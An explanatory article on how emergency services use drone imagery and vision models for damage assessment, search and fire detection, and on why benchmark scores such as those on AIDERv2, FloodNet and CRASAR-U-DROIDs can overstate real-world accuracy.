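# Aerial drone imagery for emergency monitoring and the safety risks of vision models trained on it

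## How drone images become information for emergency managers

Emergency services fly drones, small uncrewed aircraft that carry cameras, over floods, wildfires, earthquakes and storm damage to find out what has happened and where help should go. Official documents and research papers also call them UAVs, UAS or sUAS. Some teams run the images through vision models, which are programs that learn from labelled pictures to recognise similar things in new ones, such as a flooded road, a collapsed roof or a person among trees. The results go to emergency managers, the officials who decide where to send crews and supplies.

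Speed is the main reason for using drones. Responders can launch one themselves straight after a disaster, whereas satellites and high-altitude crewed aircraft may take days to deploy and deliver pictures, according to *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large public collection of drone maps from ten US disasters. The older alternative is to send inspectors on foot, usually within 24 to 48 hours. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), which describes a comparable collection of satellite images, warns that such inspections are often dangerous.

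### Who uses drones in 2026

In a "drone as first responder" programme, a fire or police department sends a drone to an emergency call ahead of the crew. Accredited fire departments use the live video to adjust what else they send (FireRescue1, *CPSE report examines Drone as First Responder program adoption*, 2026). Tucson, Arizona, has just launched such a programme and expects its drones to arrive in two to three minutes (FireRescue1, *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls*, 2026). Gatlinburg, Tennessee, flew about 120 missions between September and mid-November, and the drone often arrived first (Carey, *Tenn. FD, PD launch 'Drone as First Responder' program*, 2026).

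*Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) reports that the US Forest Service's drone flights on active incidents rose 2,483% from 2019 to 2025, or roughly 26-fold. *UAS in Wildfire Response*, a page from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists uses including finding hotspots, mapping the edge of a fire, assessing damaged infrastructure and working at night. Crews also use drones to light controlled burns (Hossain, 2026, *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*). One US wildfire official said that AI helps staff "separate noise from reality" (Falconer, 2026, *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response*).

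After Typhoon Sinlaku hit the Northern Mariana Islands, a federal team made 41 flights over Saipan in late April, took about 38,000 images and mapped 6,000 acres. The team sent its maps to FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and to a file-sharing system with models that detect damaged electrical equipment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE DUCK Squad Expedites Typhoon Sinlaku Recovery* (2026) gives these details but no error rates for the models.

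Search teams may be the most regular users. Norwegian Red Cross volunteers used drones with infrared cameras in nearly 1,500 searches for missing people in 2025 (Trong-Johansen and Huse, *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*, 2026). In Minnesota, a drone located two lost hunters half a mile from the road (Strandberg, *Drone Locates Lost Hunters Near Hibbing*, 2026). In Arizona, officials credited drone technology with finding two missing children in under 30 minutes (Wirtz, *Drone finds 2 missing boys in Prescott Valley ravine and creek*, 2026). These rescues are good evidence for using drone cameras in searches, but they are not evidence about vision models, since a pilot watching a screen can find a person without one.

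### Why agencies want models

Drones collect too much imagery for emergency managers to look through. When Hurricane Ian struck Florida in September 2022, teams working for the state collected 46 GB on the first day, then 47, 369 and 174 GB (Manzini, Murphy and colleagues, *Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, 2023). The 369 GB day produced about 33,000 files, which would take one person about 46 hours to view at five seconds each. Over the whole response and recovery, drone teams flew 281 sorties on 44 missions (*Quantitative Data Analysis*, 2023).

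*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that recent disasters produced 47 to 369 GB of drone imagery a day, more than experts on the scene can transmit or interpret. Both ends of that range match days at Hurricane Ian, so it describes one very large response and is probably not typical. A model that runs near the disaster could replace gigabytes of photographs with a short list of buildings graded by damage. The researchers argue that managers could then, in theory, decide at least a day sooner, because they now look at most imagery the day after collection or later. Nobody has yet measured that gain in a real disaster.

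### From the flight to the decision

During the response to Hurricane Ian, each drone squad gathered near dawn at a forward operating base, received its mission and traveled to the site by road or helicopter. On some missions the pilot looked for damage and recorded video and stills of whatever seemed important, such as a broken bridge. On mapping missions the drone flew a pre-programmed back-and-forth pattern and took overlapping photographs of everything below it. The full-resolution files stayed on the drone's memory card until it landed, 20 to 40 minutes later.

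Mapping software then finds the same features in neighbouring photographs, corrects the distortions and stitches the photographs into an orthomosaic, a single map on which every pixel has coordinates. The photograph of the house is now a small patch of that map. A laptop can make a rough orthomosaic in under an hour, but a detailed one needs powerful cloud computers. Manzini and colleagues built the 52 orthomosaics of CRASAR-U-DROIDs from at least 48,236 photographs, and the stitching reduced about 691 billion pixels to 67 billion. They made 50 of the 52 with software that gives up some quality and accuracy for speed, because they expected that a model in the field would probably have to work with such maps.

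The next step, transferring the files, was the weak one in the response to Hurricane Ian. The teams had six wireless services, including satellite links, but the volume of data overwhelmed these services. Staff first drove the files to a university 40 minutes away, whose network could not handle the volume either, and then made nightly trips to the nearest county emergency centre with a working wired connection. Data managers checked the maps and put them into shared folders for local, state and federal agencies.

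Once the orthomosaic exists, a damage model assesses the buildings in it. In the system that Manzini and colleagues built, software lays outlines of known buildings over the map, and the model gives every pixel inside them a damage label. The software then adds up the labels within each outline to give each building one grade. The outlines come from an existing database and are often slightly offset from the buildings in the image, so someone may have to shift them first. The emergency manager receives a map of coloured buildings or a table with one row per building, and uses it to decide which streets the crews visit.

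Live video goes straight to a screen without being stitched into an orthomosaic. If a model processes the stream, it marks individual frames or raises an alert.

A model can also run on the drone itself. *UAV-Assisted Real-Time Disaster Detection Using Optimized Transformer Model* (2025) describes one small enough to label images on board, which avoids the delay, network dependence and privacy problem of sending pictures elsewhere. However, computing power is tightly limited because a drone can carry only so much weight and battery. This is most restrictive for high-resolution video filmed at a slant, the usual view for first scouting. *Efficient On-Board Processing of Oblique UAV Video for Rapid Flood Extent Mapping* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the computing needed. The software divides each frame into patches, uses a comparison that takes little computing to find those that have barely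 changed, and reuses its earlier calculations for them, so it processes only the rest afresh.

A drone that processes images on board can send a one-line alert over a link too weak for pictures, but whoever receives the alert may have no picture to check it against until the drone lands. Models that run on the ground start later, but they can be much larger, and a person can compare their output with the full image.

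### Resolution and the three tasks

How much a model can recognise depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. This is typically 2 to 5 centimetres in drone images and 30 to 50 in satellite images. The orthomosaics in CRASAR-U-DROIDs range from 1.77 to 12.7 centimetres per pixel, with a mean of 3.74. At that mean, a roof ten metres wide spans about 267 pixels, compared with 20 in a satellite image at 50 centimetres per pixel. A person half a metre across the shoulders spans about 13 pixels in the drone image and one in the satellite image. Flying higher captures more ground in each photograph but in less detail.

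Emergency projects use vision models for three tasks:

- Scene classification gives a whole image one label, such as flood, fire, earthquake or normal. It suits a drone that has to decide which of its many frames deserve attention, but a "flood" label does not tell anyone which house is under water.
- Segmentation gives every pixel a label, for example flooded road or destroyed building. It can trace the edge of a flood, and the building grades described above come from it.
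- Object detection draws a box around each thing of a given kind, such as a person in a forest or a flame on a hillside.

### The Joint Damage Scale

Damage scales used to vary by agency and disaster, and many required an inspector on site. Gupta and colleagues designed the Joint Damage Scale as a common scale for satellite images, with advice from NASA, FEMA and Californian fire and military agencies. CRASAR-U-DROIDs applies it to drone images. The table lists the scale's grades and the number of buildings with each label in the two collections.

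| Grade | What the image shows | Drone images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | No water, burn marks or visible harm to structure or roof | 11,269 | 313,033 |
| Minor damage | Partial burning, cracks, missing roof pieces, water around the building or a volcanic flow near it | 6,092 | 36,860 |
| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof down, a volcanic flow reaching the building, or water or mud on all sides | 2,346 | 29,904 |
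| Destroyed | Scorched, collapsed, under water or mud, or gone | 1,384 | 31,560 |
| Un-classified | The outline does not match a building | 625 | 14,011 |

The definition of un-classified follows *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025), which compares drone and satellite labels. Gupta and colleagues do not present the scale as authoritative. They accept that descriptions broad enough to fit every disaster will produce some inconsistent labels, and that grades based on overhead images cannot be as precise as on-site inspections.

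In a flood, minor and major damage are hard to tell apart from the air, because the scale lists water surrounding the structure under minor damage and a building surrounded by water or mud under major damage. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) points out that the surroundings are also part of the label in a flood. A model can therefore assign the correct grade by recognising water, whatever the state of the house.

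### Counting errors

Intact buildings outnumber destroyed ones by about eight to one in the drone collection, and the imbalance makes plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, a poor guide. Researchers therefore report precision and recall for each class. Precision is the share of the model's "destroyed" labels that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly destroyed buildings that the model found. The F1 score combines the two as

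F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a tornado hits 100 buildings and destroys 10. A model labels 8 buildings destroyed and is right about 6 of them. Its precision for that class is 6/8, or 0.75, its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67. It labels the other 92 buildings standing and is right about 88 of them, for an F1 of 0.97. The macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.82. Accuracy is 94%, even though the model missed four of the ten destroyed buildings.

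A model that labels all 100 buildings as standing still has 90% accuracy, but its F1 for destroyed buildings is zero and its macro F1 falls to 0.47.

Macro F1 has a limitation too, because it counts every confusion between damage grades equally. Calling a destroyed house "major damage" lowers the score for destroyed buildings as much as calling it "no damage" does, even though the second mistake is far worse for the people inside.

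### How errors do harm

Missing a person or fire is the most serious error, because the result looks the same as when nothing is there. The search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023, produced 98.9 GB of drone imagery. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023) shows a detector from that search failing to mark members of the search party visible in the image. If searchers treat an area as cleared because the model marked nothing there, a similar miss can lead them to stop looking where the missing person is.

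The same detector often marked tree limbs and rocks as people. Such false alarms waste time and, on steep ground or near a fire, needlessly expose crews to danger. Fire detectors have similar problems. *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures ...* (Baydemir, 2026), a review of technology for finding and fighting wildfires, lists hot surfaces that resemble fire, smoke that degrades the image, and thermal crossover, in which an object and its background reach such similar temperatures that the infrared contrast between them disappears.

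Most detectors attach a confidence score to each finding, and the operator chooses how high the score must be before an alert goes out. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also flags more rocks by mistake. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the team can handle. A team with one helicopter and an hour of daylight can handle fewer than a team with twenty volunteers at desks.

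Wrong damage grades cause harm more slowly. Managers use the grades to see which areas the disaster affected and to direct aid, so a street whose grades are too low may wait longer for help. If a model overrates some houses and underrates as many others, the total for a county may be about right even though individual households lose out on aid. But if it underrates one type of building everywhere, the total is too low, and so is the share of aid that goes to places where people live in such buildings.

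The harm an error causes also depends on how people check the model's output before acting on it. In the 2024 hurricane deployment, researchers inspected every model output before emergency managers received it. Such a check works well against false alarms, since a person can usually tell within seconds that a flagged object is a rock. It catches misses only if the person also looks at the images in which the model found nothing, but models are used because nobody has time to look at them all. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) reports that three methods together narrowed the imagery from the Wu-Murad search to four images with possible signs of a person. Checking those four is easy, but it does not reveal any signs the methods missed in the other images.

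When a drone acts on its own detections, no person screens out the false alarms first. *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (Zander, 2026) reports that crews in Aspen, Colorado, are trying out large drones that drop water or retardant with AI assistance. If such a drone released its load without human approval because its model misclassified a sun-heated roof as a fire, the drop would waste the load and the minutes needed to refill, and might endanger people underneath.

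Emergency managers seem willing to trade accuracy for speed. In tabletop exercises in Florida, they were open to working with 50% accuracy if the information arrived within a day, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. That preference is reasonable when the alternative is no information, but accuracy is the wrong measure to use. A model that graded every building in CRASAR-U-DROIDs "no damage" would be 52% accurate, with a macro F1 of about 0.14, and would not find a single damaged building.

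## Accuracy on held-out images from the same collection

Most published scores for disaster models come from studies in which researchers gather labelled images into one collection and split it, usually at random. They train the model on one part, typically 60 to 80% of the images, and use a smaller validation part to choose settings, such as when to stop training. They then run the finished model on the remaining images, the test set, and count its errors.

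The model was not trained on the test images, so a high score rules out simple memorising, and a low score is a good reason to reject the model. But the test images come from the same websites, places and sometimes flights as the training images. Images of the next disaster will not, so a high score is much weaker evidence that the model will work well on them.

### The first collections

In an early study, *Disaster Monitoring using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Deep Learning*, Kamilaris and Prenafeta-Boldú (2018) searched Google Images for aerial views and kept 544 pictures in five groups: collapsed buildings, fire or smoke, floods, forests and rivers, and towns. They took VGG, a network already trained on everyday photographs, added a new final layer and trained it on 444 of the pictures. The model labelled 91 of the other 100 correctly.

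With only 100 test images, the 95% confidence interval around that 91% runs from about 84 to 95%. The figure is probably also a little high, because the researchers seem to have used the test images to choose their settings. Picking the best of several test results raises the reported score even when the model is no better. The researchers tried five ways of dividing the collection and kept the best, which scored 3 to 6 points above the others. They also stopped training after 30 passes through the data because the score had dropped to 88% by the 35th.

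In four of the nine errors, the model confused collapsed buildings with ordinary towns. In another three, it confused floods with collapsed buildings or with cities on lakes and rivers. Kamilaris and Prenafeta-Boldú suggested leaving such cities out of the training images. That might improve the score, but a model used over real floods has to distinguish rivers from floodwater.

A year later, *Deep-Learning-Based Aerial Image Classification for Emergency Response Applications Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Kyrkou and Theocharides, 2019) introduced AIDER, a larger collection of 2,545 images showing fires, floods, collapsed buildings, traffic accidents and normal scenes. Most came from search engines, YouTube, news sites and existing image databases, and some from the researchers' own drone. Nearly half showed normal scenes, because a drone in use mostly films those. To allow for that imbalance,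 the researchers reported the average of the five class accuracies. Their small network, ERNet, reached 90.1%, compared with 91.9% for VGG16, which takes up about 200 times as much memory.

AIDER has since grown, but copyright kept many images out of the public version. That version has 6,433 images, 4,390 of them normal. Two papers that report results "on AIDER" may therefore have used different images as well as different splits.

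### AIDERv2

The successor, AIDERv2, is now commonly used to compare small vision models for drones. Its data card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 16,723 images in four classes: 2,405 of earthquake damage, 5,070 of floods, 4,384 of fires and 4,864 of normal scenes. The dataset has a fixed split, including 1,654 test images, so different teams can test on the same images.

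Models score highly on held-out images from the same collection. The usual measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size, so common classes count for more than they do in macro F1. *DiRecNetV2* (Shianios, Kolios and Kyrkou, 2024) reported 0.964 for a network with about 800,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *GlimmerNet* (Nedeljković, 2025) reported 0.966 with only 31,204 parameters. Earthquake damage was the hardest class for GlimmerNet, with a recall of 0.921, which means it missed about 19 of the 239 earthquake images in the test set.

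AIDERv2 gives each image one label, but disasters can occur together, as when an earthquake starts a fire. Shianios and colleagues collected 300 images that each show two disasters and used them to test networks trained only on single-disaster images. DiRecNetV2's weighted F1 fell to 0.614, and it found only 28% of the fires. ConvNeXt Tiny, a much larger network, found about 70% of them, although it had scored lower than DiRecNetV2 on the ordinary test set (0.940). Choosing between the two by AIDERv2 score would therefore have meant picking the worse fire detector for these scenes.

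### Making a network small enough for a drone

To fit a network onto a drone's limited computer, designers cut the number of parameters and the number of calculations per image. They mostly rely on early downsampling, lighter convolutions and quantisation.

Early downsampling means shrinking the image soon after it enters the network. Each time a layer halves the width and height, the next layer has a quarter as many positions to process. ERNet halves them after every convolution except the last two. Downsampling loses fine detail, though much of it is already lost when the photograph is reduced to ERNet's input size of 240 by 240 pixels. A person who spans 13 pixels in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide spans less than one after that reduction. This matters little for recognising a flooded town, but it makes such a network useless for finding a hiker unless the software first cuts the photograph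 into tiles.

A convolution is a small filter that slides across the image and responds to a pattern such as an edge. An ordinary layer has a separate filter for every pairing of input and output channels, a channel being one filtered version of the image. With 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels, it needs

64 × 128 × 9 = 73,728 weights.

A separable convolution first filters each input channel on its own and then mixes the channels one pixel at a time. It needs

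64 × 9 + 64 × 128 = 8,768 weights,

or about an eighth as many.

Kyrkou and Theocharides added these changes one by one and measured the effect of each. Their plain network scored 88.0% and took up 7 MB. Separable convolutions lowered the score to 85.4% and saved only half a megabyte, because the final layers used most of the memory. Replacing those layers with simple averaging and small convolutions cut the size to 0.2 MB and raised accuracy to 87.7%. Shortcut connections, which add a block's input to its output, raised it further to 90.1% at 0.3 MB, which is 1.8 points below VGG16. On a small computer mounted on a drone, the final network processed about nine images a second, while the larger networks processed three at most.

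Quantisation stores a trained network's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32, which makes the file smaller and the arithmetic faster. *UAV-Assisted Real-Time Disaster Detection Using Optimized Transformer Model* applies it to a transformer, a type of network that relates each patch of an image to others. The transformer was far bigger than ERNet, with 27.5 million parameters and a size of 107 MB. The paper tests it on AIDER, on a collection of fire images called DFAN, and on DisasterEye, a new collection of 2,751 images from sources such as Google Images and YouTube. DisasterEye has eight classes, including landslides, mudslides and armed conflict, and mixes drone images with pictures taken on the ground.

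The 8-bit version took up 33 to 37 MB and processed about 45 images a second on a Jetson Nano, a computer small enough for a drone. Accuracy fell from 98.3 to 97.7% on AIDER, from 93.1 to 91.0% on DFAN and from 90.2 to 89.5% on DisasterEye. The smaller losses may be partly chance, since another 8-bit method scored slightly higher on DisasterEye than the original network did. A third method lost 2.7 points there, so the choice of method matters. These figures combine all classes, so a loss of half a point could be spread evenly or fall mostly on one class, which would matter a lot to an emergency service if that class were fire.

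A small network can apparently come close to a large one on this kind of test. It is less clear whether it can beat one, although GlimmerNet scored 0.966 and ConvNeXt Tiny 0.940. Nedeljković describes all the models he compares as trained for 300 passes through the data. But the larger networks' scores match, to three decimals, those published earlier by Shianios and colleagues, who trained the networks for only 40 passes, starting from weights learned on everyday photographs. GlimmerNet also gained 0.021 from random alterations to its training images, such as blur and colour shifts, which is most of its lead over ConvNeXt Tiny. A small parameter count also does not guarantee speed. Nedeljković has not yet timed GlimmerNet on a drone's computer, because standard software has no fast code for its unusual layers.

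### FloodNet and RescueNet

Two other collections contain images from real emergency flights, with every pixel labelled. One of them, *FloodNet* (Rahnemoonfar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020), shows the aftermath of Hurricane Harvey in Texas. Responders photographed Fort Bend County and other affected areas from 200 feet between 30 August and 4 September 2017. Labelling took about an hour per image. The labels separate flooded from non-flooded buildings and roads, and floodwater from natural water such as rivers. A building counts as flooded if floodwater touches at least one side of it.

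RescueNet shows the aftermath of Hurricane Michael in 2018 and grades buildings on four levels, from no damage to total destruction. Its 4,494 images are split into 3,595 for training, 449 for validation and 450 for testing.

*Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (Ung, Habault and colleagues, August 2026) uses both collections to test a two-step system for counting damaged buildings. First, the object detector Grounding DINO draws a box around each building. Then a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, counts the buildings in each damage class. The researchers merged RescueNet's minor and major damage into one class because the two are hard to tell apart from the air.

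They scored the counts with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average count).

A perfect counter scores 1. A program that gives the average count for every image scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

On RescueNet, Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model from late 2025, scored −1.21 on its own. It scored 0.51 when given boxes from a detector trained on only 100 labelled images. A detector trained on all 4,044 training and validation images to find and grade buildings by itself scored 0.53. The combination is no more accurate than a well-trained detector, but it needs far fewer labels. That could be an advantage in the first days after a disaster, when there has been little time to label images.

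On FloodNet, by contrast, the best score came without boxes. InternVL, an open model small enough that it might one day run on a drone, scored 0.76 without boxes and 0.47 with perfectly placed ones. Ung and colleagues suspect that a box draws the model's attention to the building and away from the water around it. They also found that many buildings in FloodNet are labelled as flooded when only the road to them is under water. This contradicts the written definition and lowers the score of a model that follows it.

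A detector can also count buildings well but locate them badly. Without extra training, the stand-alone detector scored about 0.3 on FloodNet. It drew roughly the right number of boxes, but they were in the wrong places, and hardly any closely fitted a real building. Its output might be acceptable to a county that wants a total, but a crew could not use it to find the flooded houses.

### Why the scores can mislead

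The data split and training settings can affect accuracy more than the choice of network. *VeloxNet* (Ferdaus, Ioup and colleagues, 2026) tested a new small network on AIDER and retrained several older ones for comparison. The GlimmerNet study includes five of those older networks in its own comparison on AIDER.

| Network | Weighted F1, GlimmerNet study | Weighted F1, VeloxNet study |
|---|---|---|
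| EfficientNet | 0.950 | 0.676 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.930 | 0.729 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.915 | 0.640 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.908 | 0.735 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.890 | 0.753 |

The scores differ by 14 to 28 points between the two studies, and the order is almost reversed, with SqueezeNet last in one and first in the other. The VeloxNet study used a different training procedure and 3,207 training images, about a quarter fewer than the 4,310 in the GlimmerNet study. Papers often claim that a new design beats its rivals by one or two points. When results vary this much between studies, such a small lead is weak evidence of which network an emergency service should buy.

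AIDER and DisasterEye come largely from the web, where people publish striking photographs. A search for "flood" returns scenes that somebody has already recognised as a flood, and rarely the dull or ambiguous frames that make up most of what a drone records, such as wet tarmac, a muddy field or thin haze over a wood. If the normal images come from different sources than the disaster images, a model may also learn the look of the source, such as a news agency's colours or compression, and still score well on held-out images.

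Web pictures are also taken from unknown heights, so the same object can appear at very different sizes. *Beyond Damage Assessment* (2026) describes a model that identifies recyclable materials in debris. The model was 93.8% accurate on its own test set but 71% accurate on a selection of AIDER images. Differences in scale seem to have been part of the reason, since some of the AIDER patches covered much more ground than those the model was trained on.

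Random splits create a further problem when a collection contains near-copies. On a mapping flight, one house appears in several overlapping photographs. Suppose researchers put a random 80% of a flight into the training set. A test photograph from the middle of the flight has one neighbour before it and one after it, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

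Ung and colleagues found that photographs from the same flight sequence sometimes fall into both the training and test parts of RescueNet and FloodNet, so a model can be tested on houses it has effectively seen already. They did not measure how much this raises the scores, and the effect probably varies between models. Frames from online videos cause the same problem, and they are why DFAN contains duplicates. The simple remedy is to put each flight or video entirely in either the training set or the test set.

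FloodNet and RescueNet each cover one hurricane, so even with a clean split, the test images show the same region's roofs, trees and soil as the training images. FloodNet's images also all come from the same height and the same week. It has fewer independent examples than flooded buildings, because its 3,573 flooded buildings appear in only 275 images, about 13 per image. Over 90% of its images contain none. A model's high accuracy on FloodNet therefore shows only that it can recognise flooding in a few Texas neighbourhoods. Testing whether it can recognise flooding elsewhere requires collections that span several events, such as CRASAR-U-DROIDs, which covers ten disasters.

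### False alarms when fires are rare

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of disaster images than real flights do. In AIDERv2, for example, 71% of the test images show a disaster. Precision measured on such a test set is therefore much higher than it will be in use.

In *Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition*, Kose and Zhou (2025) mainly study deliberate attacks on disaster-recognition models, but they first tested an ordinary network, ResNet-50, on unaltered images. They took 1,000 images per class from AIDERv2 and kept 100 per class for testing. The network labelled 93.25% of the 400 test images correctly.

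| Class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Fire | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Flood | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Normal | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The network flagged 98 of the 100 fire images, and those 98 made up 84% of all its fire alarms. The rest follows:

- All fire alarms: 98 / 0.84 ≈ 117
- False alarms: 117 − 98 = 19
- Share of the 300 non-fire images that raised one: 19 / 300 ≈ 6.3%

Suppose the network performs just as well on a real patrol, where fires are much rarer. The next table applies the same two rates, 98% and 6.3%, to 10,000 images.

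| Images that show fire | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4, as in the test | 2,450 | 475 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 627 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 633 | 1.5% |

The network performs equally well in every row. Only the number of non-fire images changes, and each one could trigger a false alarm. At one image per second, a 20-minute flight over ground with no fire would produce about 76 false alarms.

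The real figures would probably be worse, because a third of the non-fire images in the test showed floods and another third showed earthquake damage, and the network rarely confused either with fire. It mislabelled four earthquake images and two flood images, so at least 13 of the 19 false fire alarms came from the 100 normal images. On an ordinary patrol nearly every image is normal, so the false alarm rate would be at least 13%. If 1 image in 100 showed fire, only about 7% of the alarms would be real.

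A better network helps, but most of its alarms would still be false if fire were rare. On the full AIDERv2 test set, GlimmerNet has a precision of 0.966 and a recall of 0.972 for fire, which implies a false alarm rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, about 44% of its alarms would be real if 1 image in 100 showed fire, and about 7% would be real if 1 in 1,000 did.

These figures measure accuracy on individual images, whereas a crew cares about fires. A drone usually photographs the same fire many times, so the model may well detect in the next frame a fire it missed in the last. Software could also wait for several alarms in a row before alerting anyone. This would remove false alarms that last for a single frame, but not those caused by something that stays in view, such as a dust cloud that looks like smoke in every frame. Tests on separate, shuffled images cannot show how common these persistent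 false alarms are. Researchers would have to run the model on whole flights, including the long stretches when nothing is burning, to find out.

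## Tests on new disasters, new places and degraded images

Emergency services nearly always use a damage model on a disaster that was not in its training images. The roofs, light, landscape, amount of damage and rules for grading it may differ from those in the training data. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. To measure its effect, researchers test models on whole disasters or regions kept out of training, or on ordinary test images with added noise, fog or clouds.

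### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each pairing of image and label occurs. A distribution shift means that

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y).

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y).

Here p(x) describes which images occur, p(y) how common each class is, and p(y|x) what a given appearance means.

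Under covariate shift, only p(x) changes, so the images look unfamiliar but a given appearance still has the same correct label. This probably affected CLARKE, the damage-assessment system that a Texas research group used after the 2024 hurricanes. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLARKE did poorly on images from Pennsylvania, which the remains of Hurricane Debby had reached. The paper attributes this to the rural mountains, which are absent from the training images. A collapsed roof has the same correct label there as in Florida, even though the surroundings differ.

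Label shift is a change in p(y), the share of images in each class. In CRASAR-U-DROIDs, about 45% of the buildings have some damage. In an exercise that Manzini and colleagues describe, drone teams mapped places where no disaster had struck, and only 31 of 320 buildings, or 10%, were damaged. If damaged and intact buildings each look the same as before, so that p(x|y) is fixed, Bayes' rule gives a correction:

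p_use(y|x) ∝ p_train(y|x) · p_use(y) / p_train(y).

Suppose a model trained with 45% damaged buildings gives a roof a 60% chance of being damaged. In a town where 10% of buildings are damaged, the corrected chance is

(0.6 × 0.10/0.45) / (0.6 × 0.10/0.45 + 0.4 × 0.90/0.55) ≈ 17%.

The roof is probably intact. The correction requires the share of damaged buildings in the town, which the emergency manager doesn't yet know and sent the drone to estimate.

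Concept shift occurs when p(y|x) changes, so the same picture has a different correct answer. For example, FloodNet contains dry houses on flooded roads that are labeled "flooded", against its written definition. A model that learned from those labels will make mistakes for an agency that follows the definition, even if the new images look exactly like the old ones. Ung and colleagues point out that definitions of damage also vary with their purpose, from sending out rescuers to settling insurance claims. More images do not help, because somebody has to relabel the old ones or tell the model about the new rule.

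Most new disasters probably bring some of each, so a single test score rarely reveals which kind of shift did the damage.

### Training on six disasters and testing on four others

The strictest published test on drone images of real damage uses the CRASAR-U-DROIDs dataset. Its 52 orthomosaics cover 68 square kilometres and 21,716 buildings, which 130 annotators labelled before reviewers checked the labels. Response commanders chose where the drones flew, so the images resemble those a model would receive in use. Manzini and colleagues assigned each disaster entirely to training or to testing.

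| Disaster | Year | Buildings | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Ian | 2022 | 14,326 | Training |
| Hurricane Harvey | 2017 | 1,336 | Training |
| Hurricane Ida | 2021 | 1,095 | Training |
| Hurricane Laura | 2020 | 478 | Training |
| Kilauea eruption | 2018 | 385 | Training |
| Champlain Towers collapse | 2021 | 4 | Training |
| Mayfield tornado | 2021 | 2,036 | Testing |
| Hurricane Michael | 2018 | 1,145 | Testing |
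| Hurricane Idalia | 2023 | 782 | Testing |
| Mussett Bayou fire | 2020 | 129 | Testing |

Splitting by disaster matters because buildings from one disaster share a roof style, soil, season and cause of damage, and were often photographed by the same drone. With a random split, a model can use these shared features to recognise damage in the test images, but they will not help it in the next disaster.

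Manzini and colleagues trained eight models for 36 hours each on the 17,624 buildings from the first six disasters, then tested them on the 4,092 from the other four. They sampled the training images so that the five labels appeared about equally often. This trains a model on rare labels more often but may also lead it to overestimate damage.

| Model | Macro F1 on the four unseen disasters |
|---|---|
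| Attention UNet | 0.511 |
| ResNet101 with DeepLabV3+ | 0.498 |
| ScaleMAE, pretrained, with UperNet | 0.382 |
| ResNet101 with PSPNet | 0.380 |
| ScaleMAE, not pretrained, with UperNet | 0.310 |
| Plain UNet | 0.258 |
| ScaleMAE, pretrained, with Segmenter | 0.175 |
| Random guessing | 0.175 |
| ScaleMAE, not pretrained, with Segmenter | 0.119 |

These scores are for building outlines that people had shifted to fit the image. With the original outlines, the best model scored 0.492. That model, Attention UNet, compresses the image into a summary, rebuilds a full-size map of labels from it, and learns which details from the earlier layers to bring back in. It scored almost three times as high as random guessing, so it learned something that carries over to new disasters. But 0.511 is low for a system that helps decide where crews go. A model would score about that on the "destroyed" class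 if half of its "destroyed" labels were wrong and it missed half of the destroyed buildings. The true figures for each class may be better or worse.

The test is harder than its description suggests because the training disasters include no tornadoes or wildfires, which account for 53% of the test buildings. Hurricane Ian accounts for 81% of the training buildings, so the models learned mostly from one storm in one state.

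Distribution shift may not explain all of the low score. The scale has five labels, and minor and major damage are hard to tell apart from the air. The "un-classified" label counts for a fifth of macro F1, although only 3% of the buildings in the collection have it. The comparison doesn't include the same models' scores on unseen buildings from the six training disasters, which are needed to isolate the effect of the shift.

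The split also trains models on a later disaster than the one it tests them on, a flaw its designers acknowledge. The models were trained on Hurricane Ian (2022) and tested on Hurricane Michael (2018), whereas a model in use is trained on past disasters and applied to later ones. Manzini and colleagues found no way to keep the disasters separate, put them in chronological order and still have a useful test set. Researchers who add other training data also need to check that it doesn't overlap with the test set. RescueNet's photographs of Hurricane Michael are part of the raw imagery behind CRASAR-U-DROIDs, so a model trained on RescueNet has probably been trained on images of some of the test buildings.

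### Why a few disasters are not enough

If the 4,092 test buildings are independent, the margin of error for a model's accuracy is at most about 1.5 percentage points either way. That margin applies only to accuracy on these four disasters. A prediction about the next disaster has a sample size of four, because each disaster counts as one observation.

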